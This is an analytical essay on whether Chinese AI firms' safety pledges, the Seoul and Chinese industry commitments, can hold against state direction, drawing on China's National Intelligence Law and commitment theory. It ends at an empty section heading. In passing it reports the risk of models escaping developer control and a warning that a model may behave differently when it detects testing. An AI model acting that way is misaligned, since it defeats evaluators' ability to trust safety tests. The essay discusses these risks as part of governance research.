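# Whether Chinese AI companies' safety commitments are independent of state direction

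## The safety pledges and the companies that signed them

An AI safety pledge is a public, voluntary promise by a company about how it will test, secure, release or withhold its AI models. Most such pledges concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time, and the severe harm they might do, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping their developers' control. Chinese companies have signed two. The British and South Korean governments announced the first in Seoul in May 2024, and a Chinese industry alliance issued the second that December. Critics argue that a Chinese company's promise is only as good as Beijing's intentions, because the Chinese state can direct any company it likes. How far that is true depends on Chinese law, how the companies have behaved, what they promised and who wrote the promises.

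### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments date from 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the 16 original signatories. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), included a statement by Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, on "the crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety". Zhang brought up the commitments again in China the next month, at a conference of the Beijing Academy of AI, according to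 *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the year by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety.

The full text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI governance documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets one deadline for each company, which is to publish a safety framework before the next summit, hosted by France in February 2025. In a safety framework, a company names the severe risks it tests for and explains what it will do when a model poses one. The framework has to set thresholds at which a risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company had adequately reduced it, and the company must check how close its models come to them. It also has to explain how the company will keep risks below the thresholds, for instance by changing a model's behaviour or guarding its unreleased weights (the numerical parameters that make up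 a trained model), and what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway. For that case, the signatories made the strongest promise in either pledge: they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

The companies kept considerable discretion. Each sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. It may change its approach if it publishes its reasons, and it may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal too many commercial secrets.

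The Seoul commitments also give governments a role. Companies should define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and should share with these actors what they cannot publish. Zhipu can therefore consult Beijing without breaching the commitments, just as OpenAI can consult Washington. Signatories owe outsiders an account of how governments take part, "if at all", in assessing the risks of their models and their adherence to their own frameworks. This clause allows open consultation but not secret state direction of a risk assessment.

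The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for the commitments, shows a single update, on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the new signatories as the American firms Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI. These additions brought the total to 20 companies, three of them Chinese.

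Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the Seoul summit. Singer (2025), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, reported in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached Chinese companies beforehand, and cautioned against attributing the low turnout to lack of interest. The turnout is also weak evidence of whether Beijing directed the companies' decisions. If Beijing had wanted Chinese companies to sign, more than one presumably would have, and if it had objected, Zhipu would probably not have signed. But a government that wanted one token signatory would have got the same result.

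### The Chinese industry commitments

Seven months after Seoul, 17 Chinese companies signed their own pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) gives the date as 24 December 2024. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and a subsidiary of ByteDance signed, and none had joined the Seoul commitments. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI also signed. The other eight were China Mobile and the AI arm of China Telecom, both state-owned operators, along with Ant Group, SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, Fourth Paradigm and the security firm 360.

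The text, which AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) reproduces in English, has six commitments. In brief, the companies promise to:

1. appoint a leader and a specialised team for AI safety, set "realistic safety risk baselines", take suitable precautions with open-source projects, and manage risk throughout development and deployment;
2. red-team their models before each release or update, which means having experts attack them in search of dangerous behaviour, and test large models for reliability in fields such as healthcare, finance and law;
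3. protect training data against deliberate corruption and users' data against leaks;
4. monitor and attack-test the hardware and software that their AI systems run on, and prepare for incidents;
5. disclose their safety measures and tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries;
6. study the risks of newer applications, such as robots and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), and share the findings.

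Much of this matches the Seoul text. Signatories of both pledges promise to red-team their models, make someone inside the company responsible for safety, and publish what a model can and cannot do. Singer found some identical wording and concluded that the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one. The Chinese signatories promise more on data and infrastructure. The Seoul text also has no counterpart to their precautions for open-source projects. This addition matters because several Chinese developers publish their models as open weights, which are parameters that anyone can download and modify and that nobody can recall.

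The Chinese text lacks the provisions of the Seoul commitments that could stop a release: thresholds for severe risk, a duty to publish a safety framework and a promise to withhold a model. The "baselines" in its first commitment are the closest equivalent, but companies do not have to publish them or hold back a model that falls short of one. The text also sets no deadline. A company could largely meet all six commitments with a named officer, a red team and decent documentation, and still release every model it builds.

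A promise to withhold a model bears directly on the critics' charge, because it is the kind of promise that a government eager to have the model would most want a company to break. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are the only Chinese companies that made this promise by signing one of these pledges. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent did not, so Beijing has no such promise of theirs to override. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it welcomed AI, after its earlier crackdown on the technology industry. This is a plausible guess, and if it is right, the state's priorities shaped the pledge before anybody signed it.

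The word "safety" raises a separate doubt. The Chinese term, *anquan*, covers both safety and security, and officials also use it for political security. In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Alex Colville pointed out that 10 of the 17 signatories had contributed to a set of standards, published in 2025, whose list of risks starts with violations of "core socialist values". He infers that the signatories probably understood safety in their pledge in much the same way. Their work on the standards is weak evidence for this on its own, because developers of public chatbots in China have to pass tests for such risks anyway, and the six commitments don't mention political content. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), written after a visit to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, provides better support. It says that Chinese frontier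 labs generally treat safety as a matter of complying with government rules. A company with that outlook could do all the red-teaming it promised without testing for the dangers that the Seoul summit focused on.

### Who convened the Chinese pledge

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which issued the commitments, is an industry body whose secretariat is a state institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). CAICT is a research academy under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and its president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general. According to CAICT's report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), the academy drafted the commitments that the companies signed and issued them through the alliance.

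Governments were also involved in the Seoul commitments, for which Britain and South Korea secured the signatures. But neither government had any power over Zhipu in China, whereas the ministry that oversees CAICT helps govern the industry in which every Chinese signatory does business. State involvement does not necessarily weaken a pledge, however. CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on their safety teams and test datasets, and cited the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic as reference points. By CAICT's count, 18 companies had disclosed some of their practices by July 2025. State pressure in this case was for more disclosure, although Concordia AI found the disclosures generic.

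The Chinese Communist Party decides the country's priorities, and ministries and other government bodies carry them out. Because the same people often hold posts in both the party and the government, observers call the two together the party-state. In early 2025, for example, Ding Xuexiang was both executive vice-premier and a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's seven-member top body. When the party's Central Committee called in July 2024 for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI", Concordia AI considered it certain that the state would act on the call but quite unclear how. Institutions can still compete within this system, and several in Beijing and Shanghai spent the second half of 2024 vying to become the national AI safety institute.

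### The 2025 restatement

That competition ended in a coalition in February 2025, when a group of institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) on the margins of the Paris summit. They present it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its founding members are Tsinghua and Peking universities, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, three state-backed laboratories, and two research institutes under the industry ministry, one of them CAICT. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, describe its main job as representing China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test models itself. They think the government backs it mostly because it wants to take part in international discussions, and they credit several of its leading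 figures with real concern about catastrophic risks. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning body, confirmed the government's support in July 2025. At that point the association had no staff or budget of its own, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025). It was still active in July 2026, when it organised a meeting recorded in Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026).

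On 26 July 2025, at the association's session of the World AI Conference, CAICT and other member institutions released an expanded version of the December pledge. Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, reprinted the announcement with the full text. The first five commitments are unchanged. The sixth no longer mentions agents and robots, and now includes a promise to assess and prevent the misuse of AI "in high-risk scenarios", without naming any. A new seventh commitment covers international cooperation and public education. The pledge still contains no thresholds and no promise to halt.

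AI Frontiers called DeepSeek "conspicuously absent" from this second round, but the announcement lists no company as a signatory. The text presents the restatement as an initiative of the association's members, and none of the association's founders is a company. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reported that a new website of CAICT and the alliance showed the original 17 signatories, which include DeepSeek, and five additional ones: Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An Xin and ZTE. DeepSeek signed the December 2024 text and, on this evidence, has not withdrawn from it. It is unclear whether CAICT ever asked companies to sign the restatement separately.

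### The companies

The signatories range from start-ups to state-owned telephone operators, so their ties to the state differ, and those ties can change after a company signs. DeepSeek was a private start-up when it made its pledge, but Graylin and colleagues report that the state now owns part of it. Zhipu is now listed in Hong Kong, where it raised about HK$31.4 billion in July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree.

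| Company | What it is | Seoul commitments | Chinese industry commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | Beijing start-up behind the GLM models, with Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi among its backers | May 2024 | December 2024 |
| MiniMax | Shanghai start-up that makes multimodal models and character chatbots | February 2025 | December 2024 |
| 01.AI | Start-up founded by Kai-Fu Lee, a former Google and Microsoft executive | February 2025 | December 2024 |
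| DeepSeek | Developer of R1, the open-weight reasoning model that shook financial markets in January 2025 | No | December 2024 |
| Alibaba | E-commerce and cloud group that develops the Qwen models | No | December 2024 |
| Tencent | Owner of the messaging app WeChat and developer of the Hunyuan models | No | December 2024 |
| Baidu | Operator of China's best-known search engine | No | December 2024 |
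| ByteDance | Developer of TikTok; signed through its subsidiary Volcano Engine | No | December 2024 |
| Huawei | Maker of telecoms equipment and of the Ascend AI chips | No | December 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | Start-up with Alibaba's backing that releases open reasoning models | No | No |

### Legal force

Neither pledge is legally binding. The Seoul commitments are voluntary by their own terms, and the Chinese ones rest on "industry self-regulation". Neither text sets a penalty or gives anyone the power to enforce it. A company that breaks its pledge risks its reputation only if somebody notices, so the disclosure clauses are more important than they look. AI Frontiers judged in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, and they faced no sanction under the text.

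A voluntary pledge does not give a company legal grounds to refuse a lawful government order, in the United States or in China. Chinese pledges are therefore not unusually weak just because Chinese law overrides them. Critics who consider them weaker need to show that the Chinese state has wider powers to issue such orders, more reason to issue them, or a better chance of keeping them secret.

A pledge can also become the basis for law. Singer points out that in 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups under CAICT officials produced recommendations and a joint industry pledge that became the basis for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the 2024 commitments also become binding rules, a company that broke them would be defying the state, and they would hold for as long as the government chose to enforce them.

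## What it means for a pledge to be independent of the state

Whether a pledge is independent of the state depends on who prompted it, whether the company could keep it against the state's wishes, and whether outsiders would hear about it if the company could not. A record of keeping the pledge is not enough, because officials may have drafted it. Even if the company wrote the pledge itself, it can still break it after a single phone call from a ministry.

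### Origin, performance and disclosure

A pledge has independence of origin if the company chose to make it without prompting from the state. Imagine a start-up whose founders, alarmed by their own test results, promise to withhold any model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Two years later a security agency demands such a model. The start-up has no way to refuse, and the law forbids it to mention the demand. The pledge had independence of origin, but the founders can't keep it or tell anyone that they have broken it.

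Independence of performance means that the company could keep the pledge even if the state wanted it broken. Suppose a ministry drafts the same promise, and a second company signs it only to stay on good terms with the ministry. Another agency later orders the company to hand over a model it has withheld. The company challenges the order in court and wins, but the hearing is closed and the company may not reveal it. The company has kept its promise despite the agency's order, even though it never wanted to make that promise. If it had lost, nobody outside would have known that the promise was broken.

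A pledge has independence of disclosure if the company can tell outsiders that the pledge has been broken or overridden. Suppose a third imaginary company signs its ministry's pledge and must obey any order to break it, but may legally publish every such order. The pledge cannot stop the state from overriding it, but outsiders can learn from the published orders when to stop relying on it.

A pledge's origin matters mainly as evidence of how the company would behave if the state left it alone, and it is hard to establish from outside. The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes the same difficulty with individual experts. A prominent person in China may be repeating a message on instruction, but where the leadership has not settled its view, experts have considerable leeway, and what they say is some indication of what they think. By that reasoning, a pledge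 made before the leadership settles its view is better evidence of a company's own views than one made afterwards. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments two months before the party's Central Committee called for AI safety oversight, which is slight evidence that it chose freely. The evidence is only slight because, as Singer notes, China had already signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI risk, in November 2023.

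### Influence, incentives, requests and orders

A government influences a company when managers act on what they know officials value, without being asked. It offers an incentive when it makes one choice pay better than another, for example through investment or contracts. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) studies the Chinese state as an investor in AI companies, a buyer of their products and their regulator, and these roles give the state many incentives to offer. In an informal request, an official asks for something specific that no law requires. A binding order creates a legal duty, usually with a penalty for disobedience.

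State direction means that the government decides what the company does, either through a binding order or through a request that the company cannot safely refuse. Influence and incentives leave the company a choice, even if one option is expensive. Whether an informal request counts as direction depends on what would happen to a company that refused. If the official making the request also buys the company's products and approves its next release, a polite request may leave the company as little choice as an order would.

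State pressure can also turn into formal rules over time. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that Chinese authorities discussed new export limits in July 2026 at meetings that involved Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. By October the government had proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), an account affiliated with the state broadcaster then announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. If a company had withheld a model's weights in August, outsiders could not have told from that decision alone whether it was keeping a safety pledge, obliging the officials it had met, or anticipating new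 rules.

They face this problem with real decisions too. Chinese technology companies refused that summer to meet a visiting delegation of advisers to the US Congress. Observers quoted in *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) took the refusals as a sign of Beijing's new approach to technology diplomacy. They may be right, but the visit came just as Washington was accusing Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models, and a company could have decided for itself that this was a bad time to meet the delegation.

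### The sceptical argument

The critics' case against Chinese pledges has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Beijing can make a Chinese developer act against its pledge.
2. In the cases that matter, Beijing would want to.
3. Outsiders would not find out.

So the pledge assures nothing beyond Beijing's own intentions.

The argument fails if any of its premises is false. If companies could refuse the state, their own intentions would matter. If Beijing had no wish to interfere, it would often leave the decision to the company, and the company's promise would again matter. If outsiders could see a breach, a broken pledge would at least warn them, and the prospect of being exposed might deter both the company and the state.

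Remler (2026) gives strong versions of the claims about Beijing's power and wishes in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. He writes that a company in China has neither the legal grounds nor the political room to refuse the party, citing among other things the National Intelligence Law, which obliges organisations to support state intelligence work. He also argues that the party treats AI as an instrument of political control, economic dominance and great-power competition. On this view, the party would be unlikely to tolerate a pledge that interfered with those aims.

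Refuting the premise about state power would require evidence of companies that refused the state without being punished, courts that protected them, or an arrangement that made compliance impossible. Evidence of delay would only weaken the premise. Remler concedes that "practical friction" slows the military's adoption of civilian technology. Officials also can't demand a withheld model unless they know it exists, so even a state with unlimited legal power may miss some chances to use it.

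Whether Beijing would want a pledge broken depends on the danger the pledge addresses. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column, argues that Chinese officials have little incentive to let autonomous machines get out of control if that threatens the party's grip on power. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar case for requiring Chinese companies to write and follow safety frameworks like those of Western firms. A global catastrophe would harm China's rulers too, and the requirement would take little effort and make one less likely. It would also make China's appeals for international cooperation more believable.

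These are good reasons to doubt that Beijing would force a company to release a model that might escape human control. They are much weaker for a model that is merely very good at breaking into foreign computer networks, because a security service might want such a model for itself. The state could ask for private access to a model the company had promised not to deploy, and the public promise would appear intact.

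The premise about secrecy is therefore stronger for some breaches than for others. A company that publishes the weights of a model it had promised to withhold does so publicly, and anyone can test the result. A private transfer to an intelligence agency leaves no public trace, so outsiders would probably learn of it only through a leak, which would be risky in China. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that open hostility to AI would have difficulty emerging there, although people can voice concerns about scams and lost jobs, especially when they frame them as responsible governance. An employee who revealed a secret order from a security agency would go well beyond those limits.

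Verification could reveal some of what a leak would. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), who works inside the Chinese system as an associate professor at Tsinghua University, accepts much of the sceptics' point. Dong writes that from Washington's perspective a pledge without external verification offers "scant reassurance, however sincere it may be", and that Beijing has its own reasons to distrust evaluations built around American companies' models. Dong proposes that third parties run repeatable tests before release, and that developers keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Cryptography can prove to an outsider that an event took place without exposing the model's weights.

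Some outside testing has begun. Thorbecke reports that Tencent published independent evaluations of severe risks with its Hy4 model, and that DeepSeek paid outside assessors to examine the risk of humans losing control of its V4 Pro model. Such tests can show that a company has misreported the model it submits, but they don't cover models it never submits. Dong also warns that a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

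### Promises under an unconstrained ruler

The sceptics' reasoning has a well-regarded precedent in economic history. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) ask why the English Crown could borrow much more easily after the Glorious Revolution of 1688 than before it. The Stuart kings obtained most of their loans under threat and repaid them unpredictably. In 1604–05 the Crown borrowed £111,891, nominally for one year, and it still owed £20,363 in December 1609. After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's assent to change its agreements, and Parliament represented the people whose wealth was at stake. Judges also became independent of the Crown. Within nine years government borrowing had grown more than tenfold, which North and Weingast take as a sign that lenders now expected the government to keep its word.

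They argue that a ruler can make a promise credible either by building a record of keeping promises or by accepting constraints that prevent him from breaking them. They doubt that a record is enough without constraints. A king who hopes to borrow again has a reason to repay, but if a war endangers his throne, the money in hand is worth more to him than any future loan.

North and Weingast wrote about a ruler's own promises, whereas an AI safety pledge is a company's promise that a ruler might override. Their reasoning still applies because the company's promise depends on the state leaving it alone, and sceptics see nothing in China that could make the state do so. Cory (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission, described a similar imbalance in Chinese data law, which places ever more obligations on private companies while preserving "maximum discretion for the state". If the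 parallel holds, pledges would be most at risk in a crisis in which China's leaders thought their own survival was at stake. Even if the state had respected pledges for years, that would be weak evidence that it would do so in such a crisis.

But a sceptic who has shown that Beijing could override any pledge must still show how often it would. North and Weingast say that unconstrained rulers honour some of their commitments, though not all. They cite research on medieval states, which mostly repaid their debts even though they could have defaulted. The major repudiations came when a more plentiful source of funds appeared.

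### How a company might bind itself

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) observed in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a person making a commitment can gain by giving up his own freedom of choice. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to take his limit seriously. But the seller can get around the limit by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet.

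A Chinese company that makes its safety commitments to its own government faces the same flaw, because the government that enforces them can also release the company from them whenever it likes. To hold against Beijing, a commitment would have to be made to someone Beijing cannot instruct, or take a form that nobody can undo. Schelling gives the example of traffic tickets that are numbered and cannot be erased. Once a police officer has written down the licence number, the driver's threats can't stop the ticket, so the officer does this before speaking to the driver. A developer could try something similar by contracting a foreign laboratory to publish the developer's test results on a fixed date, whatever the developer said later. The state could forbid the contract, but it would have to do so before it knew the results.

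Companies more often stake their reputations, which Schelling notes requires both the promise and the outcome to be public. When people cannot observe whether someone has kept a promise, he suggests tying the bargain to something they can observe, such as paying a salesman for sales rather than effort. People could observe whether a company had kept a promise to publish an outside laboratory's findings before each release, but not a promise to reduce a risk "adequately," because the company decides what is adequate.

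### The state as enforcer

A state can threaten pledges, but it can also make companies keep them. Schelling counts the "right" to be sued among the privileges of a corporation, because a company that nobody can sue has trouble making a convincing promise. Neither the Seoul commitments nor the Chinese industry commitments let anyone sue a company for breaking them, but a strong state could punish the company instead. Singer argues that the industry ministry's backing gives the Chinese commitments particular weight, since industry initiatives in China usually follow government priorities. State backing may therefore make a pledge more reliable, even though it makes the pledge less independent in origin.

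Beijing has the means to enforce safety commitments. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes how it might respond to a rogue AI by cutting the power, shutting down the internet and detaining the people responsible. But most of this would happen after an accident, whereas a safety pledge is supposed to prevent one. State enforcement would help most when commercial pressure tempts a company to break its pledge, for instance when a rival has just released a better model and investors are impatient. It offers no protection when the state itself is tempted to disregard safety.

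The state may also enforce something other than what foreign readers had in mind. The 2025 standards that China Media Project criticised emphasise political content, and a regulator could punish every violation of them without ever checking whether a model helps with biological weapons.

### A model of override and enforcement

A little arithmetic shows how these opposite effects combine. Let *w* be the chance that a company keeps its pledge when the state leaves it alone, *d* the chance that the state forces a breach, and *e* the chance that the state forces compliance. The state leaves the company alone with probability 1 − *d* − *e*, and the company then keeps its pledge with probability *w*. When the state forces compliance, the company keeps the pledge for certain, and when the state forces a breach, it never does. The overall chance that the company keeps its pledge is therefore

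(1 − *d* − *e*)*w* + *e*.

All the numbers below are illustrative, not estimates of any real company or government.

| *w* | *d* | *e* | Chance that the company keeps the pledge | Change due to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.84 | −0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.42 | +0.22 |

If a company would keep its word half the time, state direction makes its pledge more reliable when enforcement is likelier than override, and less reliable when override is likelier. The lower rows show that the result also depends on how often the company would keep its word on its own. Enforcement helps only when the company would otherwise have broken its pledge, and override does harm only when the company would have kept it. State direction therefore raises reliability when *e*(1 − *w*) is greater than *dw*. For a company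 that would keep its word nine times in ten, enforcement would have to be more than nine times as likely as override. A company that often breaks its word becomes more reliable under a government that enforces pledges strictly, even if that government sometimes overrides them.

The sceptics' conclusion is the special case of the formula in which the state always intervenes one way or the other. Then *d* and *e* add up to 1, *w* has no effect, and the chance that the company keeps its pledge is *e*. The pledge would be no assurance of anything beyond Beijing's intentions. But if *d* is 0.1 and *e* is 0.3, the state stays out of 60 percent of cases, and the company's sincerity still matters a good deal.

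A single pair of values for *d* and *e* can mislead, because a government's interest varies from one decision to the next. Suppose a company with *w* at 0.5 faces ten decisions. In nine routine ones, the state never forces a breach and forces compliance with probability 0.4, so the company keeps its pledge with probability 0.7. The tenth concerns a model with military value, for which *d* is 0.8 and *e* is zero, so the probability falls to 0.1. The average over all ten is 0.64, higher than the 0.5 the company would manage alone, but the pledge will probably fail in the one case that made a worried foreigner want it. Sceptics can therefore accept that Beijing usually makes companies behave more safely and still reject the pledge, if they can show that *d* is high in the cases that matter.

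The formula also treats *w* as fixed, which can overstate how reliable a pledge is. A company that expects the state to overrule it may not bother to build a testing team, and its pledge would then be less reliable even in years when no official intervened.

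## The National Intelligence Law and what it can compel

Western warnings about Chinese technology companies often rest on one statute, the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Remler also cites it to support the sceptics' premise about state power. The law could force a company to break a safety pledge and could also forbid it to tell anyone. Its wording applies more clearly to secrecy than to most of the promises AI developers have made.

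### What the law requires

China's legislature passed the law on 27 June 2017, and it took effect the next day. The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) has 32 articles, most only a sentence or two long. China Justice Observer, a website that summarises Chinese legislation, lists the law as amended in April 2018 and valid.

Critics usually quote Article 7, which obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep any intelligence secrets they learn. Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and safeguard the legitimate interests of individuals and organisations.

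Later articles give the agencies more specific powers. Article 10 lets them use the methods and channels they need, at home and abroad. Article 14 lets them call on relevant organisations and citizens for "necessary" help. Translators differ on how forceful this is. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, uses "demand", while *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* (Government of Canada), published by Canada's intelligence service, uses "request". The Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean either.

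Article 16 allows intelligence officers with the right documents to enter restricted premises, question people, and examine or take relevant files, materials and items. Article 17 lets them requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, but they must return the property afterwards and pay for its use and any damage. An agency may not need to compel a company, because Article 12 allows it to set up a cooperative relationship with the company and entrust work to it. A developer that sells its services to a security agency on those terms does so voluntarily.

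### Limits, penalties and remedies

How far these duties go depends largely on the words "in accordance with the law". In Article 7 they qualify the help a company owes, and in Article 14 the work for which an agency seeks help. On a strict reading, a company doesn't have to help an agency that exceeds its powers. But a company lawyer might have no way to tell whether an unusual demand is lawful, because the statute doesn't describe those powers in enough detail. Several articles defer to "relevant state regulations", and Tanner warned that officials might keep the law's implementing rules secret.

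Article 28 sets the penalties for obstructing intelligence work: discipline by the person's employer, a warning or up to 15 days' detention, and prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. Article 29 sets similar penalties for leaking related state secrets. The law doesn't fine companies, so the threat falls on the executives and engineers who refuse. Tanner notes that the law doesn't define obstruction or distinguish it from failing to help. An executive who declined to help would therefore not know whether that was an offence.

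A company that thinks an agency has overstepped can report it under Article 27. The authorities must then promptly investigate and reply, and nobody may retaliate. The law also compensates people and organisations for property they lose by helping. But reporting an agency doesn't suspend its demand. Tanner found no procedure for suspending a demand or filing a lawsuit, and thought that companies might have to complain to the same agency that made the demand. American companies have taken their own government to court over comparable demands. Tanner also noted that Chinese regulations from 2016 punish lawyers for statements deemed to threaten national security, which would make it harder to find one willing to argue the case.

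### The companion laws

Chinese officials had many of these powers before 2017. Tanner finds similar rights of entry, inspection and requisition in other legislation, especially the Counterespionage Law of 2014. According to China Justice Observer's summary of that law, an organisation must honestly give investigators the information they need about espionage and "may not refuse to do so". This wording is blunter than anything in the National Intelligence Law, but it applies only to espionage investigations. Tanner sees the 2017 law as a shift from defence to offence, because companies that previously had to help catch spies now had to help gather intelligence.

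In June 2023, the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), summarised these and related laws for American businesses in a leaflet, *Safeguarding Our Future*. The leaflet warns readers not to rely on it for legal analysis, and it describes the laws with the worst outcomes in mind, as a counterintelligence agency would. The possible effects on AI developers in the table are inferences from its summaries.

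| Law | What it requires | Possible effect on an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Law (2015) | Citizens and private organisations must help the security services when ordered | Demands for help on security matters beyond intelligence |
| Cybersecurity Law (2017) | Critical infrastructure companies must keep data in China, where intelligence services can get access to it | Access to users' conversations on Chinese servers |
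| Data Security Law (2021) | The state ranks data by its importance to state security and can block transfers abroad | Limits on sending test data, or perhaps model weights, to a foreign evaluator |
| Vulnerability reporting law (2021) | Companies must report security flaws to the authorities, and may not publish them or share them overseas until the authorities have assessed them | Delay in disclosing flaws that the developer's own attack-testing finds |
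| Counterespionage Law (revised 2023) | Espionage extends to any documents, data or materials related to national security, a term the law doesn't define | Risk for employees or testers who pass on technical findings |

The Data Security Law's power to block transfers abroad may matter more for a safety pledge than any power to compel. A developer might be willing to have a foreign laboratory examine its model but still need permission to send the laboratory what the examination requires.

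Chinese law is less settled than summaries like these can suggest. *Beyond the Worst-Case Assumptions on China's Cybersecurity Law* (2017), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, described an argument inside China over how to apply the Cybersecurity Law, which had then been in force for only four months. After Washington complained to the World Trade Organization about the law's data rules, a research institute under the Ministry of Public Security translated the complaint and published a response. DigiChina took this as a sign that some in the Chinese system worried that strict rules would hinder Chinese companies' expansion abroad. But that argument was about the economic harm of restricting data transfers, so it gives little reassurance about secret requests from intelligence agencies. The amended 2025 version of the law, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,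 still lists both national security and the protection of lawful rights among its purposes.

### Broad and narrow readings

Tanner reads the duty to assist broadly. Article 2 ties intelligence work to Xi Jinping's "comprehensive" concept of national security, which covers economic, technological and cultural affairs as well as military ones. The law doesn't define "intelligence", and no article gives anyone an explicit right to refuse. The US counterintelligence centre agrees that the law creates "affirmative" duties to give agencies access or work with them. Companies have to help with the agencies' work, but no article requires them to seek secrets on their own. The text therefore doesn't support the claim in *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, that the law compels Chinese citizens and companies to steal secrets from the rest of the world.

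Jeremy Daum, who runs the translation site China Law Translate, considers the law's text narrower and less important than its reputation suggests. Several articles support a narrow reading. Article 11 directs intelligence agencies to gather information about foreign organisations and their associates who endanger China's security and interests. Article 14 covers only "relevant" organisations and "necessary" help, and Article 19 forbids agencies to exceed their powers or infringe legitimate rights. An agency that wanted a chatbot company's help with ordinary economic planning would struggle to justify the request under Article 11, although it could cite the aims listed in Article 2.

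Analysts have drawn opposite conclusions from a change to the draft law. The May 2017 draft named enterprises among those who had to assist, but the final law refers only to organisations. Tanner thought the drafters had been made to soften the requirement, though he expected officials could still press a company's staff as individual citizens. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for the Swedish National China Centre, infers that the legislators dropped the list so that the law would cover every kind of organisation. Her reading fits the final wording better, since a company is an organisation in any ordinary sense. She also argues that nothing in the law stops it from covering a whole Chinese corporate group, including its foreign subsidiaries. If so, a Chinese developer could not put its model weights beyond the law's reach by storing them with a subsidiary in Singapore.

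The two camps disagree less than they seem to about whether the law's text matters. The Canadian analysis describes the law as making explicit what the agencies had long done in practice. Carlsson attributes the difficulty of refusing the agencies to power relations and custom, and thinks the law itself made no practical difference to Chinese citizens. The Cipher Brief argues that even repealing it would be meaningless, because the party holds itself above the law. If they are right, Article 7 is a poor basis for arguing against Chinese pledges, as Article 8 is for defending them.

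### The legal opinion that Huawei commissioned

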